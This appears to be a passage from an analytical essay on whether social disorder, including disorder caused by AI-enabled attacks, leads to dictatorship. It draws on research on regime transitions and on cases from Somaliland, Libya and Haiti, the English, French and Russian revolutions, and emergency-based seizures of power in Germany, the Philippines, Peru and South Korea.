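Somaliland, in the north-west of the same collapsed state, took a different course. Its main armed movement had fought the dictator Siad Barre, and when his government fell in 1991, the region's leaders declared independence. Clan militias then fought one another. In 1993, clan elders from across the region met for several months in the town of Borama, agreed on a peace charter and chose a civilian president. Merchants lent money to the new government, which also taxed trade through the port of Berbera. Many militiamen gave up their weapons or joined a common army.

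The settlement nearly failed when fighting broke out again between 1994 and 1996. But elections followed, and in 2003 the presidential candidate who lost by 80 votes eventually accepted the result. Opposition candidates won the presidency in 2010 and 2024, and the incumbents left office. Somaliland has gone more than 30 years without a dictator, though its democracy has serious flaws. Its leaders have repeatedly postponed elections, and in 2023 its forces lost territory in the east to local fighters who wanted to remain part of Somalia.

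People in Somaliland also strongly wanted order, but they had other ways to get it. International Alert (2021) describes a paradox in Somali politics, where leaders use clan loyalties to mobilise militias, but clan elders are also among the main mediators and can base settlements on customary law. The organisation adds that the central state under Barre had been a source of violence and predation. People who blamed his rule for their suffering had less reason to look for another strong ruler.

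Olson wrote in 1993 that nobody had ever found a large society that obtained peace through an agreement among its individual members. Somaliland, which held the Borama conference that year, does not quite contradict him, because a few hundred elders and delegates negotiated there. A couple of million people could not have bargained with one another individually, but they already trusted certain groups to speak for them, which made an agreement possible, though still difficult.

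Armed leaders may prefer elections to a dictator, as the economist Leonard Wantchekon argued in 2004 with his model of "warlord democracy". In the model, two factions that live by taxing or robbing citizens have fought to a stalemate. They would collect more if people invested, but people won't invest under a ruler who can take everything. Each faction also fears that a ruler from the other side would shut it out. Elections can reassure both the citizens and the factions, because voters can remove a government that robs them and can give each faction some share of power.

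In Wantchekon's model, warring factions agree to elections only under three conditions. The factions must depend on what citizens produce, because a faction that can live off a diamond mine has little reason to compromise. They must expect voters to divide power more fairly than a dictator would. An outside body, such as the United Nations, must supervise disarmament, because otherwise whoever disarms first is at the other's mercy. His examples include Mozambique, where the government and the rebel movement Renamo made peace in 1992 and competed in elections in 1994, supervised by a large UN mission.

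Elections after a war can also put a warlord in office. In 1997 Liberians elected Charles Taylor, the most powerful warlord in their civil war, with about 75 per cent of the vote. Many voted for him because they thought he would start fighting again if he lost. But another war began in 1999, and Taylor resigned in 2003 as rebels attacked the capital.

### Countries that stayed divided

Disorder can also last for years without leading to a settlement or a single ruler. Libya has been divided among militias since rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, and rival governments have claimed authority since 2014. One commander, Khalifa Haftar, presented himself as the man who would restore order. He gained control of the east and in April 2019 attacked Tripoli, the capital, with help from Russian mercenaries and the United Arab Emirates. Turkey then intervened on the other side, and Haftar's offensive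 failed in 2020.

The two sides agreed on a ceasefire that October, but the national elections planned for December 2021 did not take place. In early 2026, Libya still had competing governments in the east and west. Haftar had consolidated power in about half of the country. Olson's theory allows for this outcome. He argues that leaders may share power when none of them can defeat all the others, but if each has a separate territory, they may instead become autocrats of smaller domains.

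Haiti's state was failing well before gunmen assassinated President Jovenel Moïse in 2021. Gangs that had fought one another formed an alliance called Viv Ansanm, and in early 2024 they attacked prisons, police stations and the main airport, forcing the prime minister to resign. They came to control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, but few residents saw them as protectors. The gangs made their money largely from extortion, kidnapping and control of roads, and people fled the areas they took.

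Many Haitians responded by organising their own defence. In 2023, vigilantes in a movement known as Bwa Kale began blocking streets and killing suspected gang members. Foreign governments continued to deal with a weak transitional authority and supported successive international forces against the gangs. The transitional council's term ended in February 2026 with no elected government to replace it. After years of extreme insecurity, Haiti had no working state, and no strongman had taken control of the country.

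### What a would-be ruler needs

People in all these places wanted safety, so demand for order alone cannot explain why only some places got a ruler. Money made a large difference, and a ruler who wants to consolidate power needs an income that rivals can't match. Congolese groups settled where they could tax something valuable, and Somalia's courts grew as merchants moved their payments to them from the warlords. Libya has far more money than Somalia but stayed divided, partly because each side could draw on oil revenue or foreign sponsors.

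He also needs fighters who obey him. The Taliban and the courts could promise safe roads only because their men generally took down checkpoints instead of setting up their own. A commander whose troops rob travellers may win battles, but traders have no reason to pay him more than they are forced to.

Protection is easier to provide under rules that people already recognise, because fewer people need watching and strangers can trust the same judge. Islamic law had this effect across the clans of southern Somalia. Somaliland's customary law had a similar effect, but it helped people reach a settlement without giving one man all the power. Shared rules can therefore either help or hinder a strongman.

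Foreign involvement had equally mixed effects. It helped the Taliban win, destroyed the Islamic Courts, kept both sides fighting in Libya and helped the warring sides in Mozambique disarm. We can't tell from a few well-known cases how often collapse leads to each outcome. But in most of them, foreign governments influenced who ruled at least as much as local opinion did.

These findings make it less clear that disorder from AI would lead to a strongman. If cheap AI tools let many groups attack one another, they could increase the disorder while making it harder for any one group to defeat the rest. The likely result would be closer to eastern Congo or Libya than to one state that imposes order. That would change if one government, army or AI company had much better defences than everyone else and could refuse to share them.

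A would-be dictator may have a better opportunity when the state's institutions survive than when they collapse completely. A warlord has to build an army, a tax office and courts while rivals are trying to kill him. Revolutionaries who overthrow a working state, or officers who seize one as they did in the Sahel, can take over existing institutions. AI that frightened people and discredited their government, but left its ministries and army intact, could therefore help a would-be dictator more than AI that destroyed the state.

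## Revolutions that ended in dictatorship

Famous revolutions are a poor guide to how often upheaval ends in tyranny. People often cite Oliver Cromwell, Napoleon Bonaparte and the Bolsheviks as evidence that it does, since all took power after a revolution had brought down an old government, but revolutions that lead to ordinary elections seldom become famous. Political scientists have therefore tallied what followed most revolutions and collapses of autocracies in the past century.

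### How often one dictatorship follows another

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), tracked 280 autocracies that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group its leaders come from. A shah's son who succeeds his father continues the same regime, but when clerics replaced Iran's shah in 1979, one autocracy ended and another began. More than half of the autocracies that broke down gave way to a new autocracy.

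Democracy followed in fewer than one case in five when a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion forced a regime out, but in nearly three-quarters of cases when the regime lost an election or its own members changed the rules. This does not prove that force prevents democracy, because Geddes and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between the countries. Dictators who rule alone, for example, rarely negotiate their way out and tend to leave few institutions that could support a democracy. The odds of democracy also improved after 1990.

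The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Bartkowski (2017), writing for an organisation that promotes civil resistance, summarises their results. Five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, a country had a 57 per cent chance of being a democracy, compared with 6 per cent after a successful violent one. The chance of civil war within ten years was 28 per cent after nonviolent campaigns and 42 per cent after violent ones.

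These rates differ partly because the two studies count different things. Geddes and colleagues put mass uprisings in the same category as coups and invasions. If a ruler gives in to crowds, holds an election and loses, they classify it as an exit without coercion, but Chenoweth and Stephan might count it as a successful campaign. Geddes and colleagues also look at the next regime, while Chenoweth and Stephan look at the country five years later.

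Chenoweth and Stephan's most relevant figures for the argument about AI concern countries that were already democracies. About 82 per cent were likely to remain democratic after a successful nonviolent campaign, but fewer than 17 per cent after a violent insurrection. A democracy in which rebels can organise a large armed campaign is usually in serious trouble already, so the second figure is weak evidence about how a rich country would fare under repeated cyberattacks.

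The most common kind of revolution today is what the political scientist Mark Beissinger calls "urban civic", in which huge crowds fill a city centre to force out an abusive government. In *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time* (Beissinger and Laczó, 2022), an interview about a dataset of 345 revolutionary episodes, Beissinger says these revolutions succeed unusually often but produce weak governments. They attract so many people so quickly by demanding little more than the ruler's departure. Surveys in countries including Ukraine, Egypt and Tunisia found that most participants were only weakly committed to democratic values and cared more about corruption and the economy.

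Once the ruler has gone, these allies have little to hold them together. They inherit the old state almost intact, and corruption continues at nearly the same level as before. Political freedom increases at first but tends to decline again. By contrast, according to Beissinger and Laczó, social revolutions, which try to transform a country's class structure, greatly reduced political freedom and increased political killing, but they "excelled at creating political order".

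### When the old rulers come back

An army that survives a revolution can also reverse it. Clarke (2023), in *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution*, examined 123 successful revolutions between 1900 and 2015 for attempts to restore a version of the old regime by force or other irregular means within ten years. Such attempts followed 65 of the revolutions (53 per cent) and succeeded against 22 (18 per cent of the 123).

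Old rulers tried to return about as often after violent revolutions as after peaceful ones, but their chance of success was about 50 per cent after a nonviolent revolution and 10 per cent after a very violent one. Clarke attributes the difference to the armies that violent revolutionaries build to win. In Cuba, a largely peaceful uprising in 1933 produced a divided government that fell to a coup after 100 days. Fidel Castro's rebels took power in 1959 with their own army and defeated at least three attempts to remove them, including the American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs.

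Clarke's 18 per cent understates how often revolutions end in dictatorship. The Bolsheviks built a dictatorship, but they count as survivors in this data because the tsar's supporters never regained power.

Democratic revolutions are the most fragile kind of revolution. Stanford CDDRL's *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions* describes a seminar in November 2025 at which Clarke reported that opponents had later overthrown nearly one in three of them. After Egypt's revolution of 2011, the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, tried to appease the generals, sidelined his secular allies and discouraged protest. Crowds eventually turned against him, and the army removed him in 2013. In Venezuela in 1958, by contrast, the new leaders called hundreds of thousands of people back onto the streets when officers attempted a coup, and the officers retreated.

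Egypt comes close to fitting the disorder argument. After two years of unrest, many people welcomed a general who promised stability, and *Counterrevolutions Are Much More Successful at Toppling Unarmed Revolutions* (Clarke, 2023) calls his coup "popular". The new regime killed hundreds of protesters and was in some ways more brutal than the one that fell in 2011, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2022). Sudan's generals also reversed a democratic revolution, in October 2021, but they failed to provide order, and two of them went to war with each other in April 2023.

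### England, 1642 to 1653

Many English people wanted order years before Cromwell ruled. In 1645, during the war between king and Parliament, thousands of villagers in the south and west took up clubs and farm tools to stop both armies from plundering them. These "clubmen" also called for peace and a return to familiar laws. That August, Cromwell's troops broke up one of their camps, on Hambledon Hill in Dorset.

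Parliament won the first English Civil War in 1646 with a professional force, the New Model Army. The following year it tried to disband most of the soldiers without paying what it owed them. They refused to go, seized the king and marched into London. The Crown had already lost its forces, and Parliament could neither pay nor command the soldiers it depended on for protection, so the army was the only powerful organisation still intact.

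Petitions from these years give some idea of what people outside the army wanted. In May 1648, petitioners from Kent asked Parliament to negotiate with the king, disband the army and govern by the known laws. In September, the Levellers, a radical movement based in London, asked for a stronger elected House of Commons and freedom of religion. Local gentry or activists organised these petitions, so they don't measure public opinion as a poll would, but neither group of petitioners asked for a general to rule.

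In December 1648 the Commons voted to continue negotiating with the king. The next day, soldiers began arresting members or turning them away, more than 200 in all. The members who remained set up the court that condemned the king to death. In April 1653 Cromwell used musketeers to expel them too, and that December he became Lord Protector under a constitution written by his officers. Cromwell later remarked that not even a dog had barked when he expelled the Commons. People were probably tired of Parliament, but they may also have kept quiet because an army controlled the capital.

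This rule did not outlast the war by long. Cromwell died in 1658, and his son lost power within a year. In 1660 another general, George Monck, let the excluded members return to Parliament, and a newly elected assembly restored the monarchy.

### France, 1789 to 1799

In early 1789, communities across France wrote lists of grievances, the *cahiers de doléances*, for a national assembly the king had called. They complained most about taxes and dues owed to lords, and many asked for regular assemblies to limit the government. Hardly any wanted to abolish the monarchy or replace it with a dictator.

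War soon gave France's new rulers reasons to suspend ordinary limits on power. France declared war on Austria in April 1792. A year later it was fighting much of Europe and a rebellion in the west that conscription had provoked. The elected Convention gave sweeping powers to a Committee of Public Safety. Pressure for harsh measures also came from ordinary Parisians, who were short of bread and demanded action against hoarders and traitors in September 1793. During the Terror that followed, courts passed about 17,000 death sentences, and many more people died in prison or without trial.

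But the Terror did not become permanent. French victories in the summer of 1794 reduced the danger of invasion, and members of the Convention who feared for their own lives turned on Maximilien Robespierre, the Committee's best-known member. They sent him to the guillotine and then took away most of the Committee's powers.

The next government, the Directory, held regular elections but refused to accept defeat. In 1797 it used troops to help annul results in about half the country, and in 1798 it excluded more elected opponents. Its leaders came to depend on generals, while bandits made many roads unsafe and voters lost interest.

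In November 1799, politicians in the government recruited Bonaparte for a coup. They claimed to have discovered a radical plot and used this to justify moving the legislature out of Paris. Bonaparte's soldiers then drove the lower house from its hall. The worst military danger had already passed, because French forces had won an important victory at Zurich in September.

Bonaparte asked voters to approve a constitution that had already taken effect and made him First Consul. The official result was about three million in favour and 1,562 against. The historian Claude Langlois checked the surviving records and found that only about half of the votes in favour were real. The interior ministry, run by Bonaparte's brother Lucien, had inflated the total. People also voted in open registers, so opponents had good reason to stay at home.

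The demand for order probably did more to keep Bonaparte in power than to bring him there. He set up special courts to try bandits, made peace with the Catholic Church and, by 1802, had ended the wars with Austria and Britain. These achievements made him much more popular. He crowned himself emperor in 1804, went back to war and ruled until foreign armies defeated him in 1814.

### Russia, 1917 to 1921

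The Provisional Government that replaced Russia's tsar in early 1917 could not stop soldiers from deserting or peasants from seizing land. That summer, General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander-in-chief, promised order and sent troops towards the capital, Petrograd, with the support of officers and businessmen who wanted to restore discipline. Railway workers blocked his trains, activists persuaded his soldiers not to fight, and the attempt collapsed within days.

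In 1917, villages, factories and army units passed resolutions asking for land, an end to the war, and power for the soviets, or elected councils. The Bolsheviks promised all three. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) notes that the party, often described as small and disciplined, at first suffered from internal conflict and loose discipline. When it seized power in October, its forces had almost no presence outside the major cities, but it needed only enough armed workers and soldiers in the capital to overthrow a government that few people would defend.

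An election the following month showed much more clearly what Russians wanted. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the votes for a Constituent Assembly, while the Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mostly from peasants, won about 40 per cent. The Bolsheviks shut the assembly down in January 1918 after a single session. They had already founded the Cheka, a political police force that soon arrested and shot people without trial.

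The civil war turned this weak government into a powerful one. The Bolsheviks built a Red Army of about five million men and used the war to eliminate their rivals. Many peasants resented Bolshevik troops for taking their grain but feared that the landlords would return if the Whites, the main opposing armies, won. They could support the Bolsheviks against the Whites without wanting one party to rule indefinitely.

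By early 1921 the main White armies had lost, so the emergency no longer justified the dictatorship. Sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, once among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters, demanded new soviet elections by secret ballot, free speech for workers and peasants, and the release of socialist prisoners. The Red Army stormed the base that March. Lenin's government loosened its control of the economy by replacing grain seizures with a tax, which calmed the countryside, but it also banned factions within the party and went on to destroy the remaining socialist parties.

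### Why some revolutionary regimes last

The Soviet regime survived for 74 years, compared with about 15 for Bonaparte's and fewer than six for Cromwell's Protectorate. Levitsky and Way think regimes that begin in social revolution, as the Soviet one did, last because of the violent opposition they provoke and survive. They define a social revolution as one in which a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrows the government, the old state collapses, and the new rulers try to transform society. Only 20 of the 355 autocracies since 1900 began this way.

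New revolutionary governments are usually weak but behave recklessly. They seize property, attack religious institutions or try to spread revolution abroad, and their enemies fight back. War followed 17 of the 20 revolutions. These wars destroyed some regimes, but Levitsky and Way argue that the survivors usually emerged with three advantages.

These revolutionary regimes had united leaderships because people under siege treat defection as treason. Leon Trotsky, a civil war hero, was a natural successor after Lenin fell ill, for example. But he pledged loyalty to a ruling group that had excluded him and included Stalin, whom he despised.

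They also had loyal armies and police, because the revolutionaries had built these forces themselves and put their own comrades in charge. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin removed 90 per cent of the top military officials without facing a coup. Of the 20 regimes, the military overthrew only those in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau.

Finally, war gave them the means and an excuse to destroy other centres of power. Landowners, churches, rival parties and independent unions can all help people organise against a government. Once these are gone, protests may still break out but are much harder to sustain.

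Levitsky and Way found that 71 per cent of revolutionary autocracies lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 per cent of other autocracies. If the risk of collapse were constant, about 1.1 per cent of revolutionary regimes and 5.4 per cent of the others would fall each year. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II* reports average lifespans of nearly 40 and 15 years, respectively, from related research.

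The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for wealth, economic growth, oil and type of autocracy. But the sample of 20 regimes is small, and the estimates depend on which regimes are included. Of the 20, 13 (65 per cent) had lasted 30 years by 2024. Foreign or opposing forces destroyed four young regimes, including Cambodia's Khmer Rouge and the first Taliban government. Others, such as Bolivia's, avoided a major war by compromising with their opponents, but this left rivals who could later challenge them.

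These regimes are the best historical evidence on the fifth link of the argument, whether a ruler's power outlasts the emergency. It often does, though usually not long enough to count as lock-in. Even if a regime's risk of falling were only 1.1 per cent a year, about a third of regimes would survive for a century, and none of the 20 has lasted that long yet. Mexico's regime ruled for 85 years before losing an election.

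A country can also remove its rulers and remain a dictatorship. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, the median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. But the median unbroken period of autocracy, on a common measure of democracy, was 28 years, because one autocracy often replaced another. However, Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that most countries that fell into authoritarianism over the past 30 years eventually turned back.

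### Revolutions without a dictator

The American Revolution had several of the conditions that brought Cromwell to power. In March 1783, officers of the Continental Army who had not received their pay circulated a proposal to defy Congress. Their commander, George Washington, talked them out of it, and he resigned his commission that December. His character mattered, but so did the elected assemblies that had governed the former colonies throughout the war, and the fact that most of the army had gone home.

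Demand for order came three years later, in 1786, when indebted farmers in Massachusetts closed courts to stop them from seizing property. Wealthy merchants helped pay for a force that put down the revolt. Voters then replaced the governor who had sent it, and his successor pardoned most of the rebels. The revolt also frightened politicians elsewhere and strengthened support for a new national constitution, which gave the central government much more power but divided it between a president, Congress and the courts. No military ruler emerged, though nearly 700,000 enslaved people had no protection from their owners' power.

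Bangladesh's army had a similar opportunity in August 2024, when Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled after weeks of protests in which security forces had killed hundreds of people. The army chief announced an interim government, but its leader was a civilian, the economist Muhammad Yunus. It governed for 18 months. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party won a two-thirds majority in the election of 12 February 2026, and Tarique Rahman became prime minister five days later, as Manab Zamin's *ছয় মাসে বিএনপি সরকার* (2026) recounts.

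The new government has some of the weaknesses that Beissinger describes. Mayroth (2026), in *Bangladesch nach dem Machtwechsel*, reported the first corruption allegations against it by June. Hasina's party, the Awami League, could not contest the election because the interim government had banned its activities. The party's *Is Bangladesh Following in Pakistan's Footsteps Under Tarique Rahman's Governance?* cites a human rights group that counted 73 deaths in political violence and more than 5,600 arrests of political leaders and activists between January and September 2026, though the party has an interest in making its successors look bad. Other parties can still bargain with the government. In November, Rahman held talks with the NCP, a party founded by student leaders of the uprising, which had set conditions for taking part (*What did Tarique discuss with the NCP*, 2026).

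In Nepal, protests over corruption and a ban on social media brought down the government in September 2025. More than 70 people died, and crowds burned parliament and the Supreme Court. For a few days the army was the only national institution able to keep order, but it did not take power for itself. Its chief hosted talks, and young protesters used the chat platform Discord to discuss who should lead the country. They settled on Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister and called an election for March 2026.

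The revolutions in Bangladesh and Nepal could still end in dictatorship, as Egypt's did. Clarke followed revolutions for up to ten years, and Sudan's generals waited more than two years before reversing the revolution there. But Bangladesh and Nepal show that an army may hand power to civilians even when a government collapses and people badly want order.

### What AI-driven disorder would have in common with revolutions

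Disorder from the spread of AI would probably lack a revolutionary movement. Thieves, vandals and foreign agents who attack from a distance have no mass army to occupy the capital, and most have no wish to govern. Whoever restored order would more likely come from the existing army, police or government, or from a company.

Dictatorship might also come from a force the state built to deal with the emergency. Parliament created the New Model Army to win a war and then could not disband it. A government under constant AI attack might likewise set up a powerful security agency that other institutions come to depend on. If only that agency could keep hospitals and banks running, legislators might hesitate to cut its budget or investigate its leaders.

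The risk of revolution would also depend on how AI weakened a state. In *Location and Rebellion* (2023), Beissinger finds that rural revolutions are strongly related to a state's inability to control its territory, but urban revolutions are more closely related to repression and corruption. AI could therefore help rural rebels if it made remote regions harder for governments to police. In cities, a government might face greater danger from its own response to AI attacks, for example if it used them as an excuse for mass arrests.

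Someone who took power after AI-driven disorder would lack the Bolsheviks' advantages. A wave of cyberattacks does not destroy churches, unions, rival parties or the old officer corps, and most officials would not have fought beside the new ruler. Going by the historical figures, such a regime would belong with the ordinary autocracies, about one in five of which lasted 30 years.

But those figures come from a time when rulers needed thousands of people to obey them. Levitsky and Way list several governments that fell because they could not or would not repress protests consistently, including Serbia's in 2000 and Egypt's and Tunisia's in 2011. If AI systems could watch opponents and direct armed drones with only a few trusted operators, a ruler might gain a loyal security force without first winning a civil war. Past regimes would then be a poor guide to how long such a ruler's regime could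 last.

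## Security crises used to seize power from within

A president who wants to become a dictator already has a staff and an army. He mainly needs an excuse, and a frightening attack can provide one even if nobody is calling for a strongman.

### Self-coups, military coups and slow erosion

In a military coup, officers overthrow the government. In a self-coup, a leader who holds office lawfully seizes powers unlawfully, often by closing the legislature, as Uruguay's president did in 1973 with the army's support. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) describes a slower process called executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, usually by legal means.

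A self-coup forces soldiers, judges and citizens to decide at once whether to obey, which aggrandizement rarely does. For example, a leader who persuades a court to relax a term limit weakens a check on his power without making generals decide whether to follow an order.

The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government combined emergency measures with constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir.

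Bermeo thought that aggrandizement was replacing dramatic seizures of power, but more recent figures complicate this. In Asia Times in December 2024, the political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright counted 46 attempted self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, about a third of them in the previous decade. Their count includes attempts to overturn elections, such as Donald Trump's after his defeat in 2020, which Bermeo might classify differently.

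### Why an incumbent starts ahead

About 90 per cent of constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. A colonel who sends troops into a parliament is plainly committing a crime, but if a president gives the same order under an emergency law, the soldiers may not learn for months that it was illegal.

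The president also commands those soldiers and usually has a say in who leads them, so he can promote loyal officers long before he needs them. He sees secret intelligence that his opponents can't check. After a cyberattack, he could announce that the opposition had helped foreign hackers and withhold the evidence on security grounds, as even honest governments do.

The rally effect is a less dependable advantage, because it has usually been weak except after the attacks of September 2001.

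Incumbents who attempt a self-coup usually succeed. More than four in five of the attempts that Chin and Wright counted worked, compared with about half of ordinary coups. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, which also includes dictators who extended their own rule, lists 106 attempts between 1945 and 2020, of which 86 (81 per cent) succeeded. Leaders who succeeded stayed in power for another 10.8 years on average.

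However, only about a dozen of the self-coup attempts by elected leaders since 1945, or a quarter, involved an emergency declaration. Leaders more often attacked opposition parties or interfered with elections. A security crisis is therefore one of several excuses, and many leaders don't use it.

### What emergency rule does to democracies

Bjørnskov and Voigt found that at least 137 countries had one or more emergencies between 1985 and 2014. The best-known estimate of the danger to democracy comes from *Autocratization by Decree*, in which the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

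This is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 4 per cent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, it would have a 7 per cent chance in a year of emergency rule, so decline would still be unlikely. The estimate also depends on the analysis. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of democracies over the same years and put the increase at 59 per cent.

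Selection is a more serious problem. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and a country with violent political conflict is likely to have both more emergencies and more democratic decline. Lührmann and Rooney explain in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* that the 59 per cent figure takes account of other influences such as economic development and inequality. This would not remove the effect of a leader's intentions, which are hard to measure. They partly concede the selection problem with their comparison to a fever, since a fever can be a symptom of an illness as well as make it worse.

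To address selection, Patrick Peltz separated emergencies by cause in *The abuse of emergency provisions*. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over domestic, man-made events were. If emergency powers alone were enough to cause the decline, declarations over floods and earthquakes should have the same effect as declarations over riots, so the conflict behind the emergency, or the leader's motive for declaring it, seems to matter a good deal. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would resemble a riot more than a flood, because a leader could blame somebody for it.

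Governments may also exploit natural disasters to gain power, though. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency advantages. They had expected the opposite, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Basic rights also suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare.

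### Germany, February to March 1933

Germany already had serious political violence when President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, and Hitler's own followers had caused much of it. The previous July, 18 people had died after a Nazi march through a working-class district of Altona. Franz von Papen, then chancellor, used the deaths as grounds to take over the government of Prussia, the largest German state. Because the national government still controlled Prussia when Hermann Göring joined Hitler's cabinet, he gained control of the Prussian police, and in February he enrolled about 50,000 paramilitaries as auxiliary police.

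On 27 February a fire gutted the Reichstag, the parliament building. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch communist, at the scene. Most historians think he acted alone, though some suspect the Nazis. Hitler's government announced that the fire was the signal for a communist uprising, which never came.

The next day Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and allowed the police to hold people without trial. It also let the national government take over state governments. The Reichstag had the power to revoke such decrees, but Hindenburg had dissolved it for new elections. The decree had no expiry date and stayed in force until 1945.

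Even after the police had arrested thousands of communists, the Nazis won only 43.9 per cent of the vote on 5 March. They needed two-thirds of the Reichstag to pass the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even ones that departed from the constitution. On 23 March, with Nazi paramilitaries in and around the hall, members approved it by 444 votes to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against.

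The arrests alone did not decide that vote, held less than a month after the fire. If all 81 communists and the 26 missing Social Democrats had been there and voted no, the Act would still have had 69 per cent. Hitler needed the Catholic Centre Party, and the fear felt by its few dozen politicians mattered more than the public's. They were afraid of violence and hoped he would keep his promises to the Church.

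The Act looked legal, and the decree relied on an emergency power already in the constitution. Germany's case therefore combines self-coup and aggrandizement. It also shows how a temporary law can become permanent, because the Act was due to expire after four years and Hitler's regime kept renewing it.

### The Philippines, 1972

Ferdinand Marcos had a more personal reason to want an emergency, because his second term as president would end in 1973 and the constitution barred him from a third. He declared martial law in September 1972, closed Congress, shut down newspapers and broadcasters, and arrested opponents, including Senator Benigno Aquino, whom many expected to succeed him.

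Marcos cited a communist rebellion and a conflict with Muslim separatists in the south to justify martial law. Both were real, but the communists' New People's Army had only about a thousand regular fighters. Bombs had been going off around Manila for months, and people still disagree about who planted many of them. On the evening of 22 September, gunmen reportedly ambushed the car of the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, who was not hurt. Marcos also used this attack as a justification. In 1986, after turning against Marcos, Enrile said the ambush had been staged, but he later denied that it was.

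Many Filipinos at first welcomed the order that martial law brought. Soldiers collected hundreds of thousands of privately owned guns, and street crime fell. In early 1973, Marcos held meetings where citizens approved a new constitution by a show of hands, and the Supreme Court declined to block it.

Martial law did not defeat the rebels. The New People's Army had more than 20,000 fighters by the mid-1980s, partly because abuses by soldiers drove people to join. Marcos had created much of the danger he claimed to protect the country from, as Tilly's racketeer does. He stayed in power until 1986, when a disputed election, an army mutiny and huge crowds forced him out.

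### Peru, 1992

Peru was in a real crisis when Alberto Fujimori took office in July 1990. Prices were on course to rise more than 7,000 per cent in a year. Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group, had been fighting the state for a decade and was setting off bombs in Lima. Fujimori's party held fewer than a fifth of the seats in the lower house.

On 5 April 1992 Fujimori sent soldiers to close Congress, suspended the constitution and dismissed many judges. He said corrupt politicians and judges were obstructing his fight against terrorism. Unlike Marcos, he had clear evidence of public consent. In polls that month, about 70 per cent supported closing Congress, and his approval rating rose from just over 50 per cent to about 80 per cent.

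But the emergency did not require Fujimori to seize power. Inflation had already fallen to about 140 per cent in 1991. That year Congress gave him wide powers to issue decrees, and then began to revise some of them. In September 1992 the police captured Abimael Guzmán, the leader of Shining Path, and the insurgency soon declined. The detectives who found him had spent months watching houses and searching rubbish, and their small unit had been formed before Fujimori became president.

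The danger was real, but Peruvians were mistaken in thinking they had to give up their institutions to escape it. The capture nevertheless made the self-coup look successful. Under pressure from foreign governments, Fujimori held elections for a new congress that November, and voters re-elected him by a wide margin in 1995. He controlled the courts and much of the press until 2000, when a video of his intelligence chief bribing a congressman brought the government down.

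### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law on television late on 3 December 2024, blaming "pro-North Korean anti-state forces". There had been no attack. His real difficulty was an opposition majority in the National Assembly that was blocking his policies and impeaching his officials. A special counsel later found that Yoon had acted to eliminate political opposition, not to answer a genuine crisis, according to IConnect Blog's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

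An appeals court found that former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a response that could justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

Yoon had also prepared the security forces. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that planning had begun by March 2024 and that he had put former pupils of his old high school in important military, police and intelligence posts. On the night of the declaration, soldiers secured the offices of the election commission but were slow to reach the Assembly. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, livestreamed himself hurrying there and asked people to come and defend it. Civilians physically blocked the troops. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* recounts that the Speaker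 had to climb a wall to get in.

The 190 members inside parliament, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Parliament could not have vetoed the declaration in advance, but the law let members demand that the president cancel it. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after announcing it. Many soldiers had been unwilling to use force. OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) links this partly to the memory of May 1980, when the military government violently suppressed protests in the city of Gwangju.

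Most people rejected Yoon's explanation at once. *73.6% Support Impeachment of President Yoon... 69.5% Say It Constitutes Treason* (The Asia Business Daily) reports a poll taken the next day in which only 24 per cent opposed impeaching him. But in a survey by the same firm in February 2025, 45.1 per cent wanted the Constitutional Court to reinstate him (The Korea Times, 2025). The questions differed slightly and the first sample was small, but the change is too large to dismiss. Yoon's supporters seem to have returned to him as the dispute became partisan. If soldiers had kept the Assembly closed for two months, he might have had a good deal of support by the end.

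The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges convicted him because he had sent armed forces to stop the Assembly from working. They did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as an insurrection in itself, because doing so might deter a president from using the army against a real threat.

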